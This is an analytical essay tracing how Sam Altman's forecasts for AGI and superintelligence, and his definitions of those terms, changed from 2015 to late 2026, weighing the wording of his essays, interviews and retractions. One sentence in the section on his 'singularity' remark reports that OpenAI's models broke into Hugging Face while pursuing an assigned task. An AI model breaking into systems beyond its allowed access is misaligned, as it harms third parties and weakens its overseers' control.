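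He was more specific about the next few years. He wrote that agents that could do "real cognitive work" had arrived in 2025, that systems that could figure out novel insights would "likely" arrive in 2026, and that robots that could do tasks in the real world "may" arrive in 2027. He was sensibly more cautious about the robots, which were two years away, than about the insights, which were one year away. For 2035 he offered only examples of what might be possible, such as solving high-energy physics one year and starting to colonise space the next.

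In 2021 Altman had put new scientific discoveries by AI in the decades after 2031, but four years later he thought that AI would probably have novel insights in 2026. Part of the difference may lie in the wording, since an insight can be much smaller than a discovery. Even so, he had moved an ability from the end of his earlier schedule to the following year. He also called this ability "AGI-like" when he described Astra to TIME.

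Altman had inside knowledge when he made the 2026 prediction. Zeff (2025), in *Sam Altman thinks AI will have 'novel insights' next year*, observed that Altman's essays often hint at what OpenAI is working on next. Such a forecast is partly an announcement of the company's plans, which makes it better informed than an outsider's guess but also gives Altman a commercial reason to sound optimistic. Zeff thought Altman was promoting AGI, and OpenAI's closeness to it, while playing down how disruptive its arrival would be.

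Altman argued in the same essay that the singularity "happens bit by bit". He wrote that exponential progress always looks vertical to people looking ahead and flat to people looking back. He had similarly written in 2017 that the merge would be gradual and that gradual processes are hard to notice. If he still believes this, he may expect the end of 2026 to be an ordinary moment on a smooth curve, when he happens to feel that the term AGI fits. That belief would also explain why none of his essays in those ten years put a date on AGI.

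Altman's last essay of the period appeared on OpenAI's website on 11 December 2025, for the company's tenth anniversary. He wrote that he believed OpenAI was "almost certain to build superintelligence" in ten more years, which means by December 2035. He was evidently less sure that OpenAI would succeed in its mission of making sure that AGI benefits everyone, since he wrote that it now looked as if the company had "a shot" at doing so. The essay did not give a date for AGI, and the interview in which he gave one appeared less than nine months later.

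Altman became much more confident about superintelligence between 2023 and the end of 2025. In 2023, he and his co-founders thought it conceivable by May 2033, whereas by the end of 2025 he thought it almost certain by December 2035. The extra two and a half years cannot account for such a large change unless he thought that nearly all the chance of success fell within them. Some of the difference may be due to the 2023 text having three signatories, who may have settled on the most cautious wording they could all accept. In his 2015 writing, 2035 was about the earliest date that fitted "decades away", but by the end of 2025 he would have been surprised if superintelligence had not arrived by that date.

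### How much weight the wording can bear

Altman had time to think about these essays, and other people reviewed some of them. He thanked seven people for reading drafts of *Machine intelligence*, including Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, and three for reviewing "Three Observations", a February 2025 essay mainly about economics. It is reasonable to assume that he deliberately wrote "possible" rather than "likely" about superintelligence in a few thousand days. His wording in the essays deserves closer reading than a slip of the tongue in an interview.

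TIME paraphrased Altman's year-end statement. Glenn Lockwood, who keeps online notes on AI forecasts, quotes the sentence from TIME, in which Heath wrote that the company "would have an internal system he would call AGI". Only the words "not quite yet", about OpenAI's position in August, are in quotation marks as Altman's own. Readers therefore cannot tell whether Altman said "will", "should" or "I expect", and in his essays the firmness of a prediction often depends mostly on that wording.

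Faster, Please!'s *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* called the June 2025 essay a serious piece "meant to inform and also persuade", beginning with a title that makes superintelligence sound manageable. Recruiting is one reason to persuade. In "Hard Startups", a blog post of February 2020, Altman advised founders that a growing company eventually has to recruit with its mission, the quality of its people and "the likelihood of massive success". An essay in which OpenAI's chief executive says that superintelligence is close helps with recruiting, whether or not he wrote it for that purpose. This gives him a reason to publish hopeful forecasts and keep his doubts short, though it does not make the forecasts insincere.

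Like the year-end statement, the essays give no probabilities. Altman wrote "conceivable", "possible", "likely", "confident" and "almost certain", but never gave a percentage. A forecast that calls superintelligence only possible by some date can hardly turn out wrong. But few people would use "almost certain" for anything below about 90 per cent, so Altman will not be able to say he had only called superintelligence possible if it has not arrived by December 2035.

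## Altman's interviews and posts, 2023 to August 2026

Altman has named dates for AGI more readily in conversation than in his essays. Interviewers have asked him about it on podcasts, at conferences and for magazine profiles, and he has raised it himself on social media. In January 2025, he told Bloomberg that AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's term as president, the closest he came to giving a date before the TIME interview. He has withdrawn or softened several of his strongest spoken and posted claims, sometimes within days, but has taken back little of what he wrote in his essays.

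### A joke on Reddit

On 26 September 2023 Altman wrote on the Reddit forum r/singularity that "AGI has been achieved internally". He did so hours after OpenAI had announced that ChatGPT would be able to see, hear and speak, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT boss says he’s created human-level AI, then says he’s ‘just memeing’*. He soon edited the comment, evidently because some readers had taken him seriously. In the added text, which DailyAI reproduced, he said that he was "just memeing" (repeating a running joke) and that "when AGI is achieved it will not be announced with a Reddit comment".

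The joke was about a rumour. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AGI Has Been Achieved Internally* traced the phrase to an 18 September post by an account called Jimmy Apples, which others had dismissed as nonsense. Someone who had built AGI would be unlikely to reveal it by quoting a rumour on a forum, so Altman's explanation is easy to believe, and the comment has no value as a forecast.

The sentence caused a stir because nobody outside OpenAI could rule it out. The newsletter's author called it untrue but conceded that "we don't really know", partly because the company had become so closed. Outsiders may be similarly unable to check the forecast Altman gave TIME when its deadline arrives at the end of 2026.

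### Davos and the end of the decade

In January 2024, Altman spoke at two events at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Switzerland. At one, organised by Bloomberg, he said that AGI could come in the "reasonably close-ish future", according to CNBC Africa, but that it would change the world and jobs "much less than we all think". At the other, he appeared with Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, and Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of The Economist. He predicted that the world would "freak out for two weeks" when AGI arrived and that people would then go back to what they had been doing. He expected a "surprisingly continuous" change, with each year's model a lot better than the last. In the view of VentureBeat, which reported both appearances, he had softened his tone since he wrote about the "grievous harm" such systems could cause.

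The phrase "reasonably close-ish" is so vague that it could mean 2026 or 2034. Altman was clearer that he thought people overestimated how much AGI would change things. He still held that view in December 2024 at a New York Times conference, where, TIME later reported, he guessed that "we will hit AGI sooner than most people in the world think" and that it would "matter much less".

In March 2024 the podcast host Lex Fridman asked Altman when humanity would build AGI. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*, he replied that he "used to love to speculate on that question" but had come to think it "very poorly formed", because people defined AGI so differently. He thought it made more sense to predict when systems would have a particular ability.

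He then answered anyway, so as not to dodge the question. He expected that by the end of the decade, "and possibly somewhat sooner than that", there would be "quite capable systems" that people would find remarkable. But he added that although people in 2024 would be amazed if they could see such systems, they might be used to them by the time the systems arrived.

Altman had declined to date AGI just before making this prediction and did not use the term for the systems he expected, so shortening it to "AGI by 2030" would be inaccurate. He also had modest hopes for the first AGI. Fridman suggested asking it whether a single theory of all physics exists, and Altman doubted that it could answer even yes or no. In 2026, by contrast, he told TIME that Astra would invent things that matter and that OpenAI was still not quite at AGI.

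### The Y Combinator interview

In November 2024 Garry Tan, the president of Y Combinator, ended an interview with Altman by asking, "What are you excited about in 2025? What's to come?" Altman replied "AGI" and said he was excited for it. He added that he was expecting a child and had never been more excited about anything.

Futurism took this as a suggestion that AGI would arrive within the next calendar year, though it also described Altman as "almost flippant". An X account that shared the clip on 8 November said that "AGI is coming in 2025". Tan had mentioned 2025 immediately before asking what was to come, so AGI was a direct answer to his question. Altman had also told him that things would go "a lot faster than people are appreciating right now".

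Other parts of the interview count against this reading. Altman said that OpenAI basically knew what to do, but that building AGI would take a while, be hard and "still take a huge amount of work". He also described OpenAI's five-step scale of progress, which runs from chatbots to AI that can do the work of a whole organisation. He thought OpenAI had reached only the second step, systems that can reason, earlier that year. OpenAI would probably have had to climb at least two more steps in about thirteen months to have AGI in 2025.

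Altman was most likely expressing enthusiasm when he answered Tan. Tan's main question was what he was excited about, and people can be excited in 2025 about something they expect in 2028. Altman's answer also came just before a personal announcement, and he may have meant it as a light way into that. Two months later he gave Bloomberg a four-year period, which would have been odd if he had expected AGI within twelve months. A viewer who saw only the clip could still reasonably have heard a forecast, because Altman did nothing in his reply to prevent that interpretation.

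### The prediction and denial of January 2025

Bloomberg published a long interview with Altman on 5 January 2025, a date confirmed by PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*. The same day, he posted *Reflections*, an essay in which he wrote that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. He told Bloomberg that "AGI will probably get developed" during Trump's term, according to TIME. That term ends on 20 January 2029, so he was allowing about four years.

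"Probably" is firmer than "possible" or "conceivable", the words Altman had used in essays about superintelligence. But he could not define the event he was predicting. In the same interview he called AGI "a very sloppy term", and Keegan (2025) reported in *Altman* that he admitted having no "deep, precise answers" about how skilled or autonomous an AGI would have to be. Two people could therefore agree that he was right about the four years and still disagree about which system was the first AGI.

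In an interview published two weeks before Trump's inauguration, Altman used the presidential term as the timeframe for his AGI forecast. This was an unusual choice for a technology forecast, and it made AGI a matter for the incoming administration. Altman had personally given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund, which he played down in the interview. His forecast was not especially bold for the time. TIME noted that Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, both thought AI systems could outsmart humans by 2026. More than 2,700 AI researchers had been more cautious in a survey, putting the chance that AI could outperform humans at most tasks by 2027 at 10 per cent.

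Over the next two weeks, a stronger rumor spread that OpenAI had already built AGI in secret. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl*, linked it partly to a post by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen. Branwen argued that OpenAI's new reasoning models could produce the data needed to train even stronger ones. He wondered whether the company had "broken out" into recursive self-improvement, so that its next models could finish the research on their own. As evidence, he said that OpenAI's employees seemed "almost euphorically" optimistic on Twitter.

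People at OpenAI tried to calm the hype. On Friday 17 January, Noam Brown, one of its leading researchers, complained of "vague AI hype" and wrote that "plenty of unsolved research problems remain". On Monday, the day of Trump's inauguration, Altman wrote that the hype was "out of control again" and added, "We are not gonna deploy AGI next month, nor have we built it." He promised some "cool stuff" but told fans to cut their expectations "100x".

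Read literally, Altman's statements that January are consistent. His post contradicted the rumour, but he had never claimed that OpenAI had already built AGI. He did not withdraw anything he had told Bloomberg or written in *Reflections*, and he did not suggest a later date. He told people to cut their expectations a hundredfold, but nobody can apply that to a forecast of AGI by January 2029.

Altman blamed Twitter for the hype without mentioning that he had helped create the expectations he was now lowering. Nolan noted that OpenAI's staff, including Altman, had been promoting the new reasoning models. Readers of *Reflections* could also reasonably wonder whether OpenAI, which was looking past AGI, had already reached it.

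Altman also had practical reasons to deny the rumour. Nolan thought that Altman and Brown might also have been responding to reports that the big laboratories were struggling to improve their models, in which case talk of secret AGI would have set OpenAI up for an embarrassing disappointment. According to TIME, the agreement then in force meant that Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, would lose access to OpenAI's models once OpenAI achieved AGI. If the public believed this had already happened, it could have caused trouble with Microsoft.

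### Forecasts for 2030 and 2028

In September 2025 Altman told the German newspaper Die Welt that he would be "very surprised" if, by 2030, there were no "extraordinarily capable models" able to do things that people cannot. Eighteen months earlier he had mentioned nearly the same date to Fridman, but he had expected "quite capable" systems by then and had been less confident that they would arrive.

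He also told Die Welt that "in another couple of years" it would become "very plausible" for AI to make scientific discoveries that humans could not make on their own, which he would be inclined to call superintelligence. Together, the two remarks give a rough range. He thought AI could well begin making such discoveries around the autumn of 2027 and would be surprised if nothing like that had happened by 2030. He seldom gives both an early date and a late one.

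Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) recounted the interview in Fortune the following June, in *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*, and called its prediction possibly Altman's "boldest prediction yet". A note at the end gives the article's original date, September 2025, but a reader who missed it might have thought that 2030 was Altman's latest estimate, when he had since made much bolder ones. The headline also goes further than he did, because an AI can do something that no person can, as chess programs already do, without surpassing human intelligence in general.

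Altman made one of those bolder forecasts in a speech at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. He said that by the end of 2028 more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside them. The Core quotes him as beginning with "If we are right", while Sharma, in *By 2028, Intelligence May Shift to Data Centres*, quotes "If our predictions hold", followed by "We could be wrong, but it bears serious consideration." Unless he made the point twice, at least one quotation is not word for word. Both include a condition and the word "could", so he was describing a possibility.

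It is unclear how to measure the world's intellectual capacity. The end-of-2028 claim is about the total amount of thinking, while AGI is about the range of things a single system can do. Millions of copies of a model that fell short of AGI might be enough to put most of that capacity in data centres, but one AGI in one laboratory would not. The claim could therefore turn out true or false whether or not OpenAI has AGI by the end of 2026.

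Altman's comments on superintelligence in the same speech are easier to compare with his earlier ones. Outlook Business reported him as saying that early versions of true superintelligence might be only a couple of years away, though The Core reported "a few years". A couple of years would mean about February 2028, roughly 1,250 days after he wrote in *The Intelligence Age* (September 2024) that superintelligence was possible in "a few thousand days". Either he had become more optimistic since then, or he was now counting "early versions" that he had left out before.

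That week he also spoke publicly at Express Adda, an event in New Delhi. Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world “not prepared” as AGI feels close* (2026) quotes him as saying that AGI felt "pretty close at this point", though he gave no date. He said that progress inside the leading laboratories was faster than he had expected, and called the pace "stressful and anxiety-inducing".

The table lists the remarks with the clearest dates, together with the year-end statement.

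| Remark | What Altman expected | By when | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lex Fridman Podcast, March 2024 | "Quite capable systems" | End of the decade | About 6 years |
| Bloomberg, January 2025 | AGI, "probably" | 20 January 2029 | 4 years |
| Die Welt, September 2025 | Models that do things people cannot | 2030 | 4 to 5 years |
| India summit, February 2026 | Possibly more intellectual capacity inside data centres than outside | End of 2028 | Just under 3 years |
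| TIME, August 2026 | An internal system he would call AGI | End of 2026 | 4 months |

Only the forecasts to Bloomberg and TIME are about AGI itself. In the little under twenty months between them, Altman brought his latest date for AGI forward by just over two years. He may not have changed his mind, because the end of 2026 also falls within Trump's term. In January 2025 he may already have expected AGI early in the term, or he may have expected it near the end.

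### The "spiritual statement"

In a Forbes profile by Richard Nieva, *Sam Altman Explains Our AI Future*, published on 3 February 2026, Altman said "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". This was one of his strongest serious claims about AGI. A few days later he told Forbes that he had meant it "as a spiritual statement, not a literal one".

The retreat had some substance, because Altman went from saying that AGI basically existed to saying that it still depended on a good deal of research. The post *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI* quotes the rest of the passage, in which he conceded that reaching AGI would take "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs" and added, "I don't think we need a big one."

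The words "basically" and "or very close to it" already left Altman some room. If the medium-sized breakthroughs were coming every few weeks, he could sincerely have felt very close to AGI while still needing many of them. But that doesn't support the claim to have "basically" built it, because many breakthroughs were still needed.

Nadella, the head of OpenAI's most important partner, disagreed with the original claim. According to iTiger's *Sam Altman's Expanding Empire*, he laughed when asked about it, said that AGI was still a long way off, and thought that neither he nor Altman should be the one to declare it. The last point matters most for the year-end statement, because Altman framed his forecast to TIME around what he himself would call AGI.

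The concession is also hard to reconcile with the confidence Altman expressed in *Reflections* a year earlier. The two are consistent if he had foreseen the breakthroughs and regarded them as part of the plan. Otherwise, he was overconfident in the essay. OpenAI had just under eleven months from the publication of the Forbes profile to make those breakthroughs if the year-end statement is to come true.

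Altman had made a similar claim before the one to Forbes, suggesting on the Big Technology podcast in December 2025 that AGI might already have "whooshed by". Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"* contrasted that remark with how little society seemed to have changed. Altman retreated from the Forbes claim, but within three weeks of the profile's publication he told an audience in New Delhi that AGI felt pretty close.

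### "In the singularity"

In July 2026 Altman said on the podcast *Invest Like the Best* that AGI was very close and that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was already near the threshold, according to 龙's Wallstreetcn article *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年* ("Altman reviews OpenAI's hardest year"). In a rare caveat, he admitted while discussing how OpenAI would pay for training that he was perhaps too confident about the company's progress and its coming models. A month later he gave TIME his shortest deadline yet.

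Later that month he went further, saying on the *Relentless* podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity" and "this is the moment." *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, a rebuttal from the University of Sydney (Riemer and Peter, 2026), dates the remark to 25 July. Altman said he had been waiting for this his whole life and that it would be "hugely positive". He recalled that ten years earlier he and his colleagues had talked about superintelligence over lunch without expecting to see it themselves.

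Altman spoke days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Some people took the break-in as a sign that the singularity had begun, but Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group, a consultancy, disagreed. He said in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that in a singularity, people would not only lose control of an AI, but the AI would also set its own goals and be able to sustain itself. The models had been trying to complete a task that people had given them, and OpenAI was still able to shut them down.

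Altman's remark is difficult to square with the TIME interview if "singularity" means the point at which machines overtake people, because that would put us in the singularity in July but not quite at AGI in August. The conflict disappears if he meant the slow process he had described in *The Gentle Singularity*, which he thought had already started by June 2025. But a claim about a process with no clear beginning is very hard to refute because, as Quiroz-Gutierrez observed, people could treat each new ability as another sign that the transformation had arrived.

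Altman also used the word "singularity" inconsistently. In a podcast released on 6 December 2026, he said that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity" (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*). Taken literally, this put the singularity in the future again, more than four months after he had said it was under way.

### What he tells different audiences

Altman's live remarks are good evidence of how he wants each audience to think about AGI. At Davos, where business leaders were worried about jobs, he told them that AGI would change jobs less than people thought. In New Delhi, during the week of the AI summit, he warned that the world was not prepared for it and proposed an international body to monitor advanced AI, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

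Two years separated those events, and the models had improved greatly, so he may have changed his mind. That explanation works less well for two interviews he gave to the same Axios reporter four days apart in September 2026. He said in one that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody" and in the other that there was no better time to start a company. His emphasis can evidently change within a week without a change in his expectations. The Next Web's *Altman sells startup optimism days after warning of ‘sobering’ AI* argued that both statements could be true and that OpenAI needed people to believe both.

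Altman's live remarks are poor evidence of how likely he thinks AGI is by a given date, because he has only a few seconds to answer and rarely gives a number. Reporters then choose which words to print, and a bold sentence makes a better headline than the doubts around it. His most quoted remarks therefore tend to make him sound more certain than he was. In the Fridman interview, for instance, he mentioned the end of the decade only after objecting to the question, and he followed it with a qualification.

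Listeners cannot tell from an interview what OpenAI has built. Altman has inside knowledge, but his tone does not reveal whether he is relying on test results, his colleagues' optimism or his own excitement. He later said he had not meant the Forbes remark literally.

### Why he retreats

Altman's reversals could mean that he holds inconsistent views, speaks loosely, or reacts to how other people take his words. The evidence differs from case to case. In January 2025 he was plainly reacting, because his post mentioned the hype and denied something he had never said, but did not withdraw his own forecast. He reacted similarly when he edited the Reddit comment to tell readers they had "no chill".

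Nieva's Forbes profile included both Altman's claim and his correction, so public reaction cannot have prompted him to back down. Altman may have been responding to Nieva, who interviewed him twice in person, according to Stellar Moments' *Is OpenAI Moving Too Fast?* (2026), a summary of a podcast about the profile. He may also have reconsidered how the words would look in print, or heard objections from colleagues. It is unclear whether Nieva pressed him or he volunteered the correction.

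The best explanation for Altman's statement to Forbes is that he was speaking loosely, mainly because his more careful view seems to have changed so little. In November 2024 he told Tan that he had expected the step from AI agents to AI that can innovate to need "medium sized or larger new ideas", although a recent demonstration had made him more hopeful about existing models. He made much grander statements over the next fifteen months, but when he corrected himself to Forbes, he returned to roughly the same position, that medium-sized advances were still needed.

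The case for inconsistency has some merit. In the same week, Altman described OpenAI with the phrases "We basically have built AGI" and "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs", which are incompatible whatever mood he was in. Nearly all the loose remarks covered here also overstated how close AGI was, and he then retreated from them. If he were merely careless, he would sometimes have made AGI sound further away than he believed. The pattern suggests that optimism, or the advantage to OpenAI of sounding close to AGI, affects what he says before he has thought about it.

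The year-end statement differs from the Forbes remark in ways that make it less likely to be another spiritual one. Altman gave a deadline, which a person speaking figuratively has little reason to do. He also told TIME in the same interview that OpenAI was not quite there yet, whereas he qualified the Forbes remark a few days later.

The Forbes episode matters more for the words "would call AGI". Early in 2026 Altman applied the label to what OpenAI had, then withdrew it within days, without any reported change in the technology. If he declares in December that OpenAI has AGI, it would be sensible to check a week later whether he stands by the claim, and to ask him how many medium-sized breakthroughs are still missing.

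## How Altman's definitions of AGI and superintelligence changed

Altman has described both AGI and superintelligence in several ways since OpenAI published its charter in 2018. Most of these descriptions are based on one of three criteria: how much of the world's paid work a system can do, whether it is as good as a typical worker, or whether it can produce new knowledge. The table compares them with the charter's definition, under which AGI must outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

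| Date | Term | What the system must do | What the test measures | Compared with the charter's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 and 2023 | AGI | Match a median human co-worker | Level of a typical worker | Mostly easier |
| February 2023 | AGI | Be generally smarter than humans | Level of people in general | Similar but vaguer |
| November 2023 | Superintelligence | Discover new physics | New knowledge | Harder but narrower |
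| February 2025 | AGI | Tackle increasingly complex problems at human level in many fields | Level of a typical worker | Easier |
| August 2025 | AGI | Do a significant amount of the world's work | Share of work | Easier |
| September 2025 | Superintelligence | Make discoveries that humans cannot make on their own | New knowledge | Harder but narrower |
| December 2025 | Superintelligence | Do the most demanding jobs better than anyone, even someone using AI | Level of the best worker | Harder |
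| August 2026 | "AGI-like" | Invent new things that matter | New knowledge | Harder but narrower |

### The median co-worker

In a September 2023 New York magazine profile, *Sam Altman Is the Oppenheimer of Our Age*, Altman said that for him AGI was "the equivalent of a median human that you could hire as a co-worker". Miessler (2023) had already written that January, in *OpenAI’s Purpose is to Build AGI, and What That Means*, that Altman had several times defined AGI as a fairly intelligent and competent co-worker. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Under Fire* traces the phrase "median human" to a 2022 interview. It also quotes Altman as saying that AGI could do anything "you'd be happy with a remote coworker doing just behind a computer", including learning to be a doctor or a very competent programmer.

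This definition is mostly an easier test than the charter's, because the system only has to match an average person, while the charter requires it to outperform humans. A remote co-worker also does no physical work, which the charter may or may not count. Altman's expectations at the time were also modest. In a joint interview with Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, he said that AI would first take over average services while human experts still outperformed machines in their own fields, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says ChatGPT would have passed for an AGI*.

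The co-worker test is harder to pass than it sounds because a system would have to keep learning after its developers had finished training it. The median adult cannot practise medicine, but many adults could learn to with years of study and supervised practice, and a system that matched such a person would need the same ability. Altman seems to have taken this requirement seriously. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, he admitted that it fell short of his personal definition of AGI because it could not learn continuously on its own, according to CNBC's *Sam Altman now says AGI, or human-level AI...*.

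It is also unclear whom Altman meant by the median human. If he meant the median member of the public, a system could pass while being worse than almost every accountant at accounting. If he meant the median person in each job, it would have to match an ordinary accountant, an ordinary lawyer and an ordinary radiologist. That version is closer to the charter's test and may be wider, since it covers every job done at a computer. Some people disliked the phrase for a different reason, including Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute, who called the comparison with median humans "a bit offensive".

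Altman did not use the co-worker definition consistently even in 2023. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which OpenAI published that February, he described AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". The Enlightened Spectator's *Artificial General Intelligence*, a critical history of OpenAI's use of the term, points out that this differs from the charter's definition. It differs even more from the co-worker definition, because a machine as clever as the median person is smarter than only half of humanity. It keeps the charter's requirement that the machine surpass people but drops the references to work and autonomy, so an economist could not use it to check whether AGI had arrived.

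### A significant amount of work

Altman's February 2025 essay "Three Observations" contains his loosest definition of AGI, a system that can "tackle increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields". jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)*, a newsletter essay on the history of the term, called this formulation "particularly weak". The criticism is fair, because Altman wrote "many" where the charter has "most" and required only human-level performance. "Increasingly complex" also sets no minimum, since a system can improve every year and still solve only fairly simple problems. A good chatbot of early 2025 arguably met this definition.

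Six months later, when asked on CNBC's *Squawk Box* whether GPT-5 had brought AGI any closer, Altman replied that AGI was "not a super useful term" because companies and individuals were using several definitions. One was AI that could do "a significant amount of the work in the world". Like the charter's definition, this one measures how much work AI can do, but it could be much easier to satisfy, since a fifth of the world's work is a significant amount and far less than most of it.

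Altman objected to that definition because the nature of work keeps changing. The objection applies equally to the charter's definition. If machines take over bookkeeping and the former bookkeepers become care workers, bookkeeping makes up less of what people are paid to do, and the machines may be no closer to outperforming humans at most valuable work. In principle, AI systems could keep improving for decades without meeting the definition. OpenAI could avoid this problem by counting only the jobs people did in 2018, when it wrote the charter, but Altman did not propose this. He told CNBC that the definition "doesn't really matter" and that people would rely on steadily improving models for more and more things.

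### Five levels and a puzzle test

By then, OpenAI had tried to replace the yes-or-no question with a scale. In July 2024 it gave Bloomberg a list of five levels of progress: chatbots; reasoners, which solve problems as well as people do; agents, which can take actions; innovators, which can aid invention; and organisations, which can do the work of a whole organisation. None of the levels was labelled AGI. At a symposium that November, Altman said that asking whether something was AGI had become "too coarse as we get closer".

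The scale gives more detail about what a system can do, but it does not define where AGI begins. In January 2025 Altman told Bloomberg that "you can find people that would call each of those AGI", as PYMNTS reported. If he is right, some people would call a chatbot AGI, although it is far easier to build than what the charter describes, while others would wait for a machine that could run a company. The top level is the closest to the charter's test and might be harder to meet, because an organisation has to coordinate many kinds of work at once.

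In the same interview Altman praised a much more exact measure, the ARC-AGI challenge. The AI researcher François Chollet designed its visual puzzles to be easy for people but hard for computers, and to show how efficiently a system learns new skills. Altman said that the organisers counted 85 per cent as a pass and that an OpenAI system had scored 87.5 per cent with no special preparation. PYMNTS ran a headline saying that the model "passes AGI threshold", but Altman had only called the challenge "a North Star toward AGI". Solving the puzzles proves little by the charter's standard, which is based on economically valuable work.

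### New knowledge

Altman was interested in machines that make discoveries well before he used discovery in any definition. In 2022 he told the investor Reid Hoffman that it was a mistake to think language models would never add to "the sum total of human scientific knowledge", according to the transcript in Hoffman's *AI for the Next Era*. He was predicting what models would do, and did not say that a model had to do this to count as AGI.

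Altman proposed a test for superintelligence at Cambridge on 1 November 2023, when he accepted the Hawking Fellowship on behalf of OpenAI's team. Someone asked whether making language models larger would lead to AGI. Altman thought it would take another breakthrough, because larger models alone would probably not do something he regarded as "critical to a general intelligence". According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman on AGI*, he then said, "Let's use the word superintelligence now". Hermiston Herald's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says that ChatGPT is not the way to superintelligence* quotes what followed more clearly: "If superintelligence can't discover novel physics, I don't think it's a superintelligence."

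Altman was asked about AGI but answered about superintelligence. He may have thought that both require the ability to discover new physics, or he may have switched terms because that seemed too high a bar for AGI. His later remarks do not settle which. According to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*, he asked the physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, whether a GPT model that worked out quantum gravity and explained its reasoning would count as AGI. Working out quantum gravity would be a discovery of new physics, which had been his test for superintelligence at Cambridge. In September 2025 he told Die Welt that AI making discoveries humans cannot make would "start to feel like" superintelligence.

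Altman then said that inventing new things that matter, as he expected Astra to do, was "very AGI-like". Axios (2026) reports that he said this at the preview for important customers, which Alex Heath attended.

These remarks could be consistent if an AGI only has to invent things that a talented person could also have invented, while a superintelligence has to find things that no person could. On that reading, Altman asked less of Astra than he had asked of superintelligence when he spoke to Die Welt. The Cambridge remark still does not fit, because people who are not superintelligent have been discovering new physics for centuries.

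All of these tests are harder than the charter's in one respect, because very few people have ever discovered new physics or invented something important. They are also easier in that research is a small part of the world's paid work, and a machine could be brilliant at it without being able to do most other jobs. Whether a machine passes also depends on the size of the discovery. A theory of quantum gravity would clearly count, but a slightly better battery coating might matter to only one manufacturer.

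### "Whooshing by"

In December 2025, Altman proposed to stop arguing about AGI. On the Big Technology podcast he said, "we've got it wrong with AGI, we never defined that", and suggested agreeing that AGI "kinda went whooshing by" without changing the world much so far. "Okay, fine, we built AGIs," he said, in a passage Windows Central quotes in full. He described the present as a "fuzzy period" in which a growing number of people think AGI exists.

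OpenAI had defined AGI in its charter seven and a half years earlier. Altman may have meant the whole field, which had never agreed on a definition. If he meant OpenAI, he was wrong, and his proposal would have excused the company from showing that its models met the charter's definition.

He also offered "a candidate definition for superintelligence", which was a system that could do a better job than any person, even one assisted by AI, as President of the United States, chief executive of a major company or head of a very large laboratory. This test is much harder than the charter's because the system must beat the best people instead of people in general, and those people may use the strongest AI they can get. It passes only if human judgement adds nothing useful to its own. The test would be difficult to run, however. A country would have to make the system president, or at least follow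 its advice, and voters would then disagree about how well it had governed.

Altman did not keep to his own proposal. In July 2026 he placed GPT-5.6 only near the threshold of AGI, according to 龙. If that threshold had already been passed in December, he must have had a different one in mind in July. In August he forecast AGI by the end of the year, and around the start of September he called the term "irrelevant" and a matter of marketing, according to *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era* (Hermes, 2026).

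### A mathematician that cannot run an office

The definitions differ most in how they classify a system with uneven abilities. A model might prove an important new theorem every week but be unable to run a small office because it forgets clients' requests within days, pays the same invoice twice and never learns how the firm wants its records kept. Such a system is plausible, since OpenAI announced Astra together with solutions to ten unsolved mathematical problems.

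The model fails the charter's test, because proving theorems is a tiny part of economically valuable work and it is bad at much of the rest. It also fails as a median co-worker, because it is far better at mathematics than the median person but couldn't do an ordinary office job well enough to keep it. It probably fails the definition in "Three Observations" too, unless the branches of mathematics count as "many fields".

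The model passes the test that Altman applied to Astra if the theorems matter to someone. If people could not have proved them unaided, it also does what Altman told Die Welt in September 2025 would start to feel like superintelligence. It could therefore be a superintelligence by that description without being AGI by the charter's definition, even though OpenAI describes superintelligence as far more capable than AGI. It is far from superintelligence by his December 2025 definition, which involves doing a president's job, because a president has to remember what happened days earlier.

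It is also hard to place on OpenAI's levels, because it belongs with the innovators at level four but is poor at acting as an agent, the level-three ability. The scale works only if systems acquire abilities in roughly the order OpenAI listed them.

### Whether he lowered the bar

Critics say Altman made AGI easier to reach and moved its grander promises to superintelligence. Heath made this argument in *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI*, published in The Verge in December 2024, after Altman told a New York Times conference that AGI would arrive sooner than most people thought and matter much less. Less than two years earlier, OpenAI had written that AGI could "elevate humanity" and give everyone "incredible new capabilities". Altman now expected that "the world mostly goes on in mostly the same way", with perhaps little change in the first couple of years. He also thought many of the safety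 concerns would not come "at the AGI moment", and he foresaw "a long continuation" from AGI to superintelligence. Heath concluded that OpenAI's leaders now seemed to use "superintelligence" for what they had once called AGI.

Heath also saw a motive, since OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft attached consequences to AGI but none to superintelligence. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, suggested another motive after Altman's appearance on CNBC. In Goldman (2025), *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift*, he said that calling AGI a useless term helped OpenAI avoid regulation while it kept building stronger models. He compared Altman to a cocaine salesman who says it is unclear whether cocaine is really a drug.

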